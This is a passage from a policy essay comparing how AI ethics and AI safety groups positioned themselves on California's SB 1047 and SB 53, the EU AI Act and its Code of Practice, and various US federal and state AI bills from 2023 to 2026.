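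Another worry was that developers could face criminal penalties for mistakenly judging a model safe. In June the committee removed the exemption that depended on such advance judgements, and in August Wiener dropped the penalty of perjury from developers' statements to the state. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) argues that the danger was small anyway, since a perjury conviction requires a deliberate lie.

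EFF objected on privacy grounds to the bill's customer checks at computing clusters. Operators would have to keep records for seven years and give them to the state on request, and EFF thought the unclear limits on these requests could allow government control over lawful models. The final bill let operators accept a company's contact details in place of an individual's, but it kept the seven-year requirement and still let the attorney general obtain the records without a warrant. However, the checks applied only to customers using enough computing power to train a covered model, which at the time meant spending about $100 million, so the records would have included very few private individuals.

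### Whether safety belongs to the model

In its letter, EFF quoted the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their essay *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) doesn't discuss SB 1047, but it questions the idea behind such bills, that safety is a property of the model. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone a link to a malicious website. The email may be an ordinary message about a work deadline. A language model asked to write it isn't shown the website, so it can't distinguish the criminal from an honest office manager. Developers could be certain that a model would never write a phishing email only if it refused to write any emails.

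Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse have to operate where the attacker uses the output. Email scanners, for instance, catch phishing whether a person or a machine wrote it. Narayanan and Kapoor also think policymakers chose 10²⁶ operations "rather arbitrarily" as the point where a model becomes dangerous enough to regulate.

The argument is convincing about phishing, but it applies less well to the harms in SB 1047. Narayanan and Kapoor were writing mainly about misuse, and they say their argument is weaker for accidents. The bill also covered disasters caused by models acting largely on their own, where there may be no malicious user whose intentions the model has failed to guess. It excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation to judge a model by the risk it adds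 beyond what people can already do.

They also argued that information about pathogens was already online and that the hard part of making a biological weapon was the laboratory work. In September 2024, during the debate over the bill, OpenAI gave a new reasoning model the company's first "medium" rating for bioweapon risk. According to Context's *Battle rages over US's first binding AI safety bill in California*, that meant the model could meaningfully help experts beyond what they could find on the internet. Experts still need a laboratory, but the rating undercuts the assumption that models only repeat what a search engine would find.

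Cullen O'Keefe, a former OpenAI policy researcher who later spoke in favor of the bill, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some precautions belong in the model and others in how people deploy it. The two had already accepted some precautions in the model, such as training it to refuse to produce child sexual abuse material. The disagreement is therefore about how much a law should rely on the developer.

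Their most useful criticism for SB 1047 is about who tests the models. A developer has little reason to find out how powerful its model would be in an attacker's hands if it can't fix the problem afterwards, so they wanted outsiders to lead such tests. Under the bill, outside auditors would check whether a developer complied with the law, but the developer would still design and run the tests itself.

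### Open-weight models

The browser maker Mozilla, the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face objected on behalf of open-source developers. Anyone can download and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and the original developer can't recall them. This is a problem for any law that holds that developer responsible.

In their letter to Wiener of 8 August, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) compared such developers to a company that makes a word processor, which nobody expects to give assurances that no customer will ever type a ransom note. They also argued that openness protects civil rights because researchers, civil society groups and regulators can test an open model more easily. They praised CalCompute, as EFF had, but didn't complain that the bill neglected present harms.

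A week later Wiener accepted a set of amendments that dealt with several of their points:

- **Standard of care.** The letter called the requirement to give "reasonable assurance" of safety open-ended. The bill now asked for "reasonable care", which the sponsors' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* describes as the most common standard in existing liability law.
- **Changing thresholds.** The three organisations thought a proposed Frontier Model Division would have too much freedom to decide which models to cover after 2027. The amendments abolished the division, but another state agency could still change the computing threshold, subject to a new board's approval.
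- **Modified models.** Researchers who spent less than $10 million adapting an open covered model would not count as its developers, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*.
- **Shutdown.** The final wording made clear that developers had to be able to shut down only the models and copies they controlled. A downloaded copy on someone else's computer was exempt.

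The third change protected people who modify models, but the original developer still had to take reasonable care over what those people might do. Brookings pointed out that a determined user could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore decide that releasing a dangerous model openly was itself careless. Existing liability law might lead to the same result, so it's unclear how much SB 1047 would have added, but the concern about open-weight models was reasonable even after the August changes.

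Investors who opposed the bill made much cruder versions of these arguments. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its allies claimed that developers would have to certify that their models could never cause harm, but the bill required reasonable assurance and specified that this did not mean "full certainty". Mozilla and its co-signers quoted that line and complained only that it was too vague.

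The August changes also weakened the bill for its supporters. Senator Scott Wiener limited the state's power to act before a harm had happened or was imminent, at the request of Anthropic, which has itself warned about catastrophic risk. Brookings considered this the most significant amendment and thought it made the bill much less protective. The Senate approved the final version by 29 votes to 9, after passing an earlier one by 32 to 1, according to Wiener's office (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*).

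### Newsom's veto and the ethics critique

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Parts of his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) resemble arguments made by ethics researchers. He objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, without considering whether a system is used in a risky setting, helps make critical decisions or handles sensitive data. This objection is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's point about context, and it applies well to the hiring tool.

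Newsom's position resembles EFF's less closely. EFF thought the focus on catastrophe was a distraction, whereas Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, which is a reason to extend the rules to more developers, but EFF was already worried that only the richest companies could comply. Newsom did not mention customer records, vague definitions or open-weight models.

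Newsom also complained that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. This was only partly accurate. The bill required a safety protocol for a covered model even if customers used it for recipes, but the protocol addressed critical harms and set no special rules for recipes. Wiener replied in the sponsors' press release that Newsom was criticizing the bill for going too far and not far enough at the same time.

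Nothing in Newsom's veto message suggests that ethics groups persuaded him. Business groups had made the same argument about context since at least June, when the California Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill regulated the technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications". In August, eight of the state's Democratic members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the bill ignored misinformation and discrimination, and warned that it could damage innovation. In September, Newsom told a technology conference that AI was "a space where we dominate, and I want to maintain our dominance", according to the news site Context.

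### What changed with SB 53

Exactly a year after the veto, California enacted a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report on each new model they release, and report serious incidents to the state. The law also protects employee whistleblowers and keeps CalCompute from SB 1047.

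SB 53 does not ban releasing dangerous models, and it has no shutdown requirement or customer checks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that legislators also removed a plan for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Its strictest duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue.

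Several groups that had held back in 2024 registered support for the new bill, alongside safety organisations such as the Future of Life Institute.

| Group | SB 1047 in 2024 | SB 53 register, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SEIU California | Support | Support |
| ParentsTogether Action | Support | Support |
| NOW | Support | Not listed |
| Accountable Tech | Support | Not listed |
| Oakland Privacy | Support if amended | Support |
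| EFF | Support if amended | Not listed |
| Mozilla | Asked for significant changes | Not listed |
| TechEquity | Not on June register | Support |
| Common Sense Media | Not on June register | Support |
| Center for Digital Democracy | Not on June register | Support |
| ACLU, AI Now, CDT, EPIC | Not on June register | Not listed |

SB 53 focuses on catastrophe as much as SB 1047 did. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, and it still doesn't cover discriminatory hiring tools. A group that objected in principle to legislating about catastrophes before present harms would have had the same reason to stay away in 2025, but Oakland Privacy didn't stay away. The removal of the customer-records provision is a likely reason for a privacy organisation, although the register doesn't give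 one.

The other groups' reasons for joining are less clear. TechEquity, Common Sense Media and the Center for Digital Democracy may have preferred a law based on disclosure, or they may have had more time to consider the subject after SB 1047 made it prominent. NOW and Accountable Tech supported the stronger bill but are missing from the second register, which suggests that a group's absence is weak evidence of its views.

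EFF's objection to the focus on catastrophe is the best documented. SB 53 removed the customer checks EFF had criticised and kept the computing cluster it had praised, yet EFF did not register support. That would make sense if its complaint about present harms mattered most. Oakland Privacy had registered the same position as EFF in 2024, but a change in the methods of regulation seems to have been enough to win its support.

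## Shared positions on the EU AI Act and on US federal and state bills

During the debate over California's SB 1047, the two communities also worked on the EU AI Act and several other US federal and state bills, on which they agreed more often. Sometimes people or groups from both communities signed the same document, and sometimes they reached the same position separately.

| Measure | What the ethics side wanted | What the safety side wanted | How they acted |
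|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties on general-purpose AI models | Developers answerable for bias and privacy harms | The same, plus outside tests for dangerous capabilities | Joint action by individuals, then parallel positions |
| NIST funding, 2024 | Full funding | Full funding | Joint action |
| Deepfakes, 2024 | Criminal penalties and protection for victims | Criminal penalties and liability for developers | Safety-led letter |
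| Senate AI roadmap, 2024 | Enforceable civil rights rules | Rules for the most powerful systems | Parallel criticism, with some safety groups applauding |
| Ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Keep state protections | Keep state protections | Joint action and parallel positions |
| California's AB 2930, 2024 | Checks for discrimination, though many disliked the draft | Little visible campaigning | Neither |

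### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by their use. The European Commission's first draft, from April 2021, put the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, and largely exempted companies whose general-purpose AI models had no set use. If a small firm had built a hiring tool on a large company's language model, the small firm would have had to answer for the tool's biases without being able to inspect the model's training data, while the large company would have had almost no obligations.

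In April 2023, weeks after Gebru and her co-authors rejected the pause letter, she and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety signed the same policy brief. *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”* (Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues, 2023) argued that general-purpose models carry risks that a later user can't remove. For instance, the models absorb narrow or biased worldviews from their training data and can reproduce people's phone numbers and medical documents. The signatories therefore asked the EU to regulate development from data collection onwards.

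Researchers from AI Now and DAIR helped lead the brief, according to the AI Now Institute. Signers from the safety side included Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and six staff members of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which studies the risks of advanced AI. They signed as individuals. Nine organisations also signed, including AI Now, DAIR and AlgorithmWatch, but none was a safety organisation.

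FLI lobbied separately for much the same thing. In *FLI Position Paper*, Brakel and Uuk (2023) supported duties on all general-purpose systems and opposed the same loophole as the brief. The EU's member states had proposed exempting developers whose instructions excluded all high-risk uses, unless they had sufficient reason to expect misuse. Both documents objected that large companies could use this disclaimer to shift their responsibilities onto smaller customers. Brakel and Uuk gave reasons from both communities, citing discrimination against disadvantaged groups as well as chemical, biological and cyber weapons.

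Brakel and Uuk of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) differed from the brief by Gebru and her co-authors on what to regulate and how to test it. Gebru and her co-authors wanted the definition to include mundane statistical models that predict health risks or allocate welfare benefits. Brakel and Uuk wanted to capture "only the most disruptive systems", and worried that a law written around ChatGPT would miss models that can act or make long-term plans. They asked for outside auditors to certify models before release, using a range of benchmarks. Gebru and her co-authors warned that narrow benchmarks could turn scrutiny into "a superficial checkbox exercise", since a face-recognition model can score well overall and still do much worse on racial minorities. FLI also wanted developers to monitor how customers used their models, which was not proposed in the brief.

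Narayanan and Kapoor also signed the brief, which dealt mostly with biases and private data that enter a model during training. Their 2024 essay on model safety, which seems to conflict with the brief's argument, was mainly about misuse. This difference may help explain why a researcher could favour duties on developers in Europe but doubt a bill like SB 1047.

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed mandatory self-regulation for these models through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Both communities had already rejected that approach. Brakel and Uuk had written that "trusting private corporations to self-police" would not sufficiently protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Gebru and her co-authors had argued that, without rules on development, companies would profit from their models while evading responsibility for them.

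In December, EU negotiators agreed on two tiers of binding duties for providers of general-purpose models. All providers must publish a summary of their training data and, with some exceptions for open models, keep technical documentation. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" have further duties on testing, security and incident reporting. The law presumes such a risk when a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 1047's main threshold. The first tier met much of the ethics researchers' demand for accountability, and the second addressed the safety researchers' concern with the most capable models. FLI did not get the mandatory outside certification it had asked for.

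### Surveillance and discrimination in the EU rules

Rights groups were much less satisfied with the rest of the Act. It bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, but makes exceptions for finding certain victims and missing people, preventing terrorist attacks and locating suspects in serious crimes. It also exempts systems used only for national security. The digital rights group Access Now, whose Daniel Leufer had signed the 2023 brief, called the Act a failure for human rights and a victory for industry and law enforcement when the European Parliament approved it in March 2024.

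Safety groups had put little effort into the law's rules on live biometric identification. Brakel and Uuk mentioned it only when arguing that outside assessments should also cover general-purpose models. FLI could therefore count the final deal as progress on its main concern, but groups that worked on policing could not say the same about theirs.

The Code of Practice led to a more direct dispute over priorities. Developers of general-purpose models can voluntarily follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Independent experts drafted it between late 2024 and July 2025, and Bengio chaired one of their working groups. Early drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers had to assess. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to an optional list. Civil society groups, including CDT's European office, objected.

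One argument for the change is that the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, while small, cheap models can also discriminate. But the definition also mentions harm to fundamental rights, and a biased model used by thousands of employers could do such harm on a very large scale.

The final Code requires developers to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks, but they decide for themselves whether discrimination counts as one. This supports the ethics community's complaint that a focus on catastrophic risks can draw attention away from present harms. Safety researchers weren't necessarily responsible, however, because companies had also lobbied for lighter obligations.

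The Act has been in force since August 2024. Its duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission was scheduled to gain the power to enforce them a year later. The Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring are the part that deals most directly with discrimination. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

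### Money for NIST

The broadest joint action of 2024 was an April letter in which more than 90 organisations asked Congress to fund AI work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), including its new AI Safety Institute. *Leading Technology Advocacy Organizations Urge Congress to Support NIST Funding Request* (Gastfriend, 2024) lists the Center for AI Safety and the public-interest group Public Knowledge among the five organisations that led the letter. The signatories included the ACLU, CDT and the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology, as well as FLI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (co-founded by Yudkowsky), OpenAI, Meta and Palantir.

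The signatories asked for $47.7 million in additional funding for NIST's research, standards and testing. NIST has no power to regulate companies, so the companies risked little by signing. The two communities also didn't have to agree on whether discrimination or catastrophe mattered more, because better ways of measuring AI systems would help with both.

The coalition was narrower on the legal status of the Safety Institute than on NIST's budget. Signatories to letters in July and October asked Congress to establish the institute by statute. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Public Knowledge signed both letters, but the ACLU, CDT and the Leadership Conference signed neither. The July letter's main argument was that standards would help businesses adopt AI faster. This may have put civil rights groups off, though their absence alone doesn't prove it.

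Congress did not pass the legislation before its session ended. The institute continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and received $10 million for the 2026 budget year, the same as in 2024.

### The deepfake letter

In February 2024, people from the safety community organised *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain*, an open letter about deepfakes, whose harms already fell mostly on women and girls. The letter asked governments to criminalise all deepfake child pornography, punish anyone who knowingly creates or spreads harmful deepfakes, and make software companies liable if users could too easily get around their safeguards. Its main author was Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley. The Center for AI Safety helped to prepare or promote it, FLI promoted it through an email campaign, and the website that hosts it belongs to a company funded by Jaan Tallinn.

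PR Newswire's announcement, *More than 300 international experts release open letter* (2024), listed Joy Buolamwini among the prominent signers, which would have made the letter a striking example of joint action. But *‘AI godfather’, others urge more deepfake regulation in open letter* (Tong, 2024) reports that her name was removed from the list after publication. The reason is unclear. Other signers included the safety researcher Stuart Russell, the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen and Sarah Gardner, head of the child-safety group Heat Initiative.

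Buolamwini's statement in the announcement still shows how close the two positions were. She called criminalising deepfake child pornography "the least we can do" and wanted the law to cover nonconsensual deepfake pornography of adults as well. She also argued that people who are already marginalised bear more of the harm. The letter noted that signers might not share the same reasons for signing. The letter is good evidence that safety groups would campaign on a present harm, but weak evidence that they cooperated with leading ethics researchers.

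### The Senate's AI roadmap

On 15 May 2024, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap for AI legislation. It followed nine closed-door forums and proposed $32 billion for AI research and development, but left Senate committees to write the bills.

FLI applauded the Senate AI roadmap. Tegmark (2024), in *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap*, was pleased that it recognised the risks of AGI, though he wanted regulation soon. Gastfriend (2024), in *Americans for Responsible Innovation Applauds Release of Senate AI Roadmap*, also welcomed it, calling it an important step.

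Civil rights advocates found much less in the Senate report that addressed their concerns. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collects reactions to it. The law professor Spencer Overton counted only three uses of the word "bias" in 30 pages. Cody Venzke of the ACLU complained that the senators merely acknowledged that "some have concerns" about disparate impact, despite extensive evidence of discrimination in hiring and housing. Public Knowledge and the Leadership Conference were more welcoming, but both wanted stronger protections.

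The safety community was not unanimous either. In *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024), Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, a safety group, complained that a year of listening sessions had produced no draft legislation. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of AI Now made nearly the same criticism, calling the sessions "a stalling tactic". Green-Lowe's group wanted a government office with authority to investigate dangerous capabilities and prepare to intervene. Kak and West wanted companies to show that products are safe before release, and they also wanted fair competition and protection for vulnerable people. One law could have included all of these measures, but the two groups argued for them separately.

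A week later, AI Now, EPIC, Color Of Change and ten other groups published an alternative agenda, *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024). Emily Bender and EFF were among its signers. It covered eleven subjects, including racial justice, immigration, labour and climate change. No safety group contributed or signed, but one contributor, Accountable Tech, later supported SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risks from AI.

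### The fight over state AI laws

In May 2025, House Republicans became a common opponent of the two communities when they proposed to bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. This pre-emption would have blocked state laws on both discrimination and catastrophic risk.

More than 140 organisations signed a letter against the moratorium, according to Demand Progress' *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure* (2025). The passage of the letter that EPIC (2025) quoted combined the two communities' concerns, warning of existing threats "such as discrimination" and of "unpredictable safety risks". Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 1047 as Encode Justice, led another coalition of 77 groups with Common Sense Media (2025), the children's advocacy group Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance. The American Federation of Teachers signed its appeal. FLI also opposed the moratorium.

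These groups could oppose the 10-year moratorium on state AI laws without agreeing on which of those laws were worth keeping. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* includes Encode's concern about "rapidly emerging risks" and the Teamsters' objection that the measure would be a disaster for working people.

On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Other powerful opponents, including 17 Republican governors and 260 state legislators, also opposed it, so the vote doesn't show how much influence the advocacy groups had. When Republicans considered putting a similar ban in a defence bill that autumn, more than 250 organisations objected (Demand Progress, *250+ Orgs to Congress*, 2025). Congress left the ban out of the bill.

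Proposals in 2026 have been harder to oppose jointly because they combine pre-emption with federal rules. A June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override state laws for three years. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A letter convened by Demand Progress and signed by SEIU, Common Cause and Public Citizen objected to the ban on state regulation itself.

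A Senate draft from September offers more to the safety community. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. A group worried mainly about losing control of AI might accept that exchange, but one that relies on state law to challenge biased hiring tools could lose its main protection and get little in return.

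### Discrimination bills in the states

In May 2024, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205, the kind of law that many ethics advocates wanted. It required companies that build or use high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit. In August 2025, legislators postponed its start from February to the end of June 2026.

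California's AB 2930, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required companies to assess automated decision tools for discrimination. Its supporters struggled to unite even the groups that wanted such a law. Consumer Watchdog's *Key AI and Data Privacy Bills Move Through CA Legislature* reports that the bill appeared to have been drafted with input from Workday, which sells hiring software. An early version applied only to tools specifically built or modified to be the "controlling factor" in a decision, so a company could have avoided the requirement by claiming its product had a broader purpose. Legislators later removed that wording.

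In August, they also limited AB 2930 to employment and dropped its coverage of state and local agencies, according to Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor*. Consumer Watchdog sent a letter supporting SB 1047, but its articles on AB 2930 describe the bill's defects without endorsing it, so the group didn't clearly back both bills.

Other people and groups backed both kinds of measure. In September 2024, Evelina Ayrapetyan of the Center for AI and Digital Policy and Tim Friedlander, president of the voice actors' association NAVA, jointly asked Newsom to sign SB 1047 and the training data bill AB 2013. SAG-AFTRA supported SB 1047 while campaigning for two bills on digital replicas, which imitate a person's voice or likeness.

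SB 1047's sponsors won support from unions and women's groups, but safety groups such as the Center for AI Safety and FLI did not visibly put comparable effort into discrimination legislation such as AB 2930 and Colorado's law. Ethics advocates could reasonably see this as one-sided. AB 2930 is a poor test of the safety groups' goodwill, though, because California's privacy agency also hesitated to support it. The agency wanted enforcement powers and stronger rules on risk assessments and opt-outs.

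AB 2930 died at the end of August 2024 without a final Senate vote, in the same week that the legislature passed SB 1047. The timing might suggest that the catastrophe bill crowded out the discrimination bill. But legislators found time for other bills on present harms, and Newsom signed all three of these:

- **AB 2013** requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data they used to train it.
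- **AB 2602** voids certain contract terms that let a digital replica replace a performer's work, unless the contract describes the intended uses reasonably specifically and the performer had a lawyer or union, as SAG-AFTRA explains.
- **AB 1836** requires consent from a dead performer's estate before anyone uses a digital replica of that person.

AB 2930 also had problems unrelated to SB 1047. Senator Tom Umberg, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, had let it through but warned that he would not vote for it on the floor unless Bauer-Kahan improved it. Her follow-up bill stalled in 2025, a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Connecticut had no equivalent of SB 1047 in 2024, yet its AI discrimination bill passed the state Senate and then died in the House after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto.
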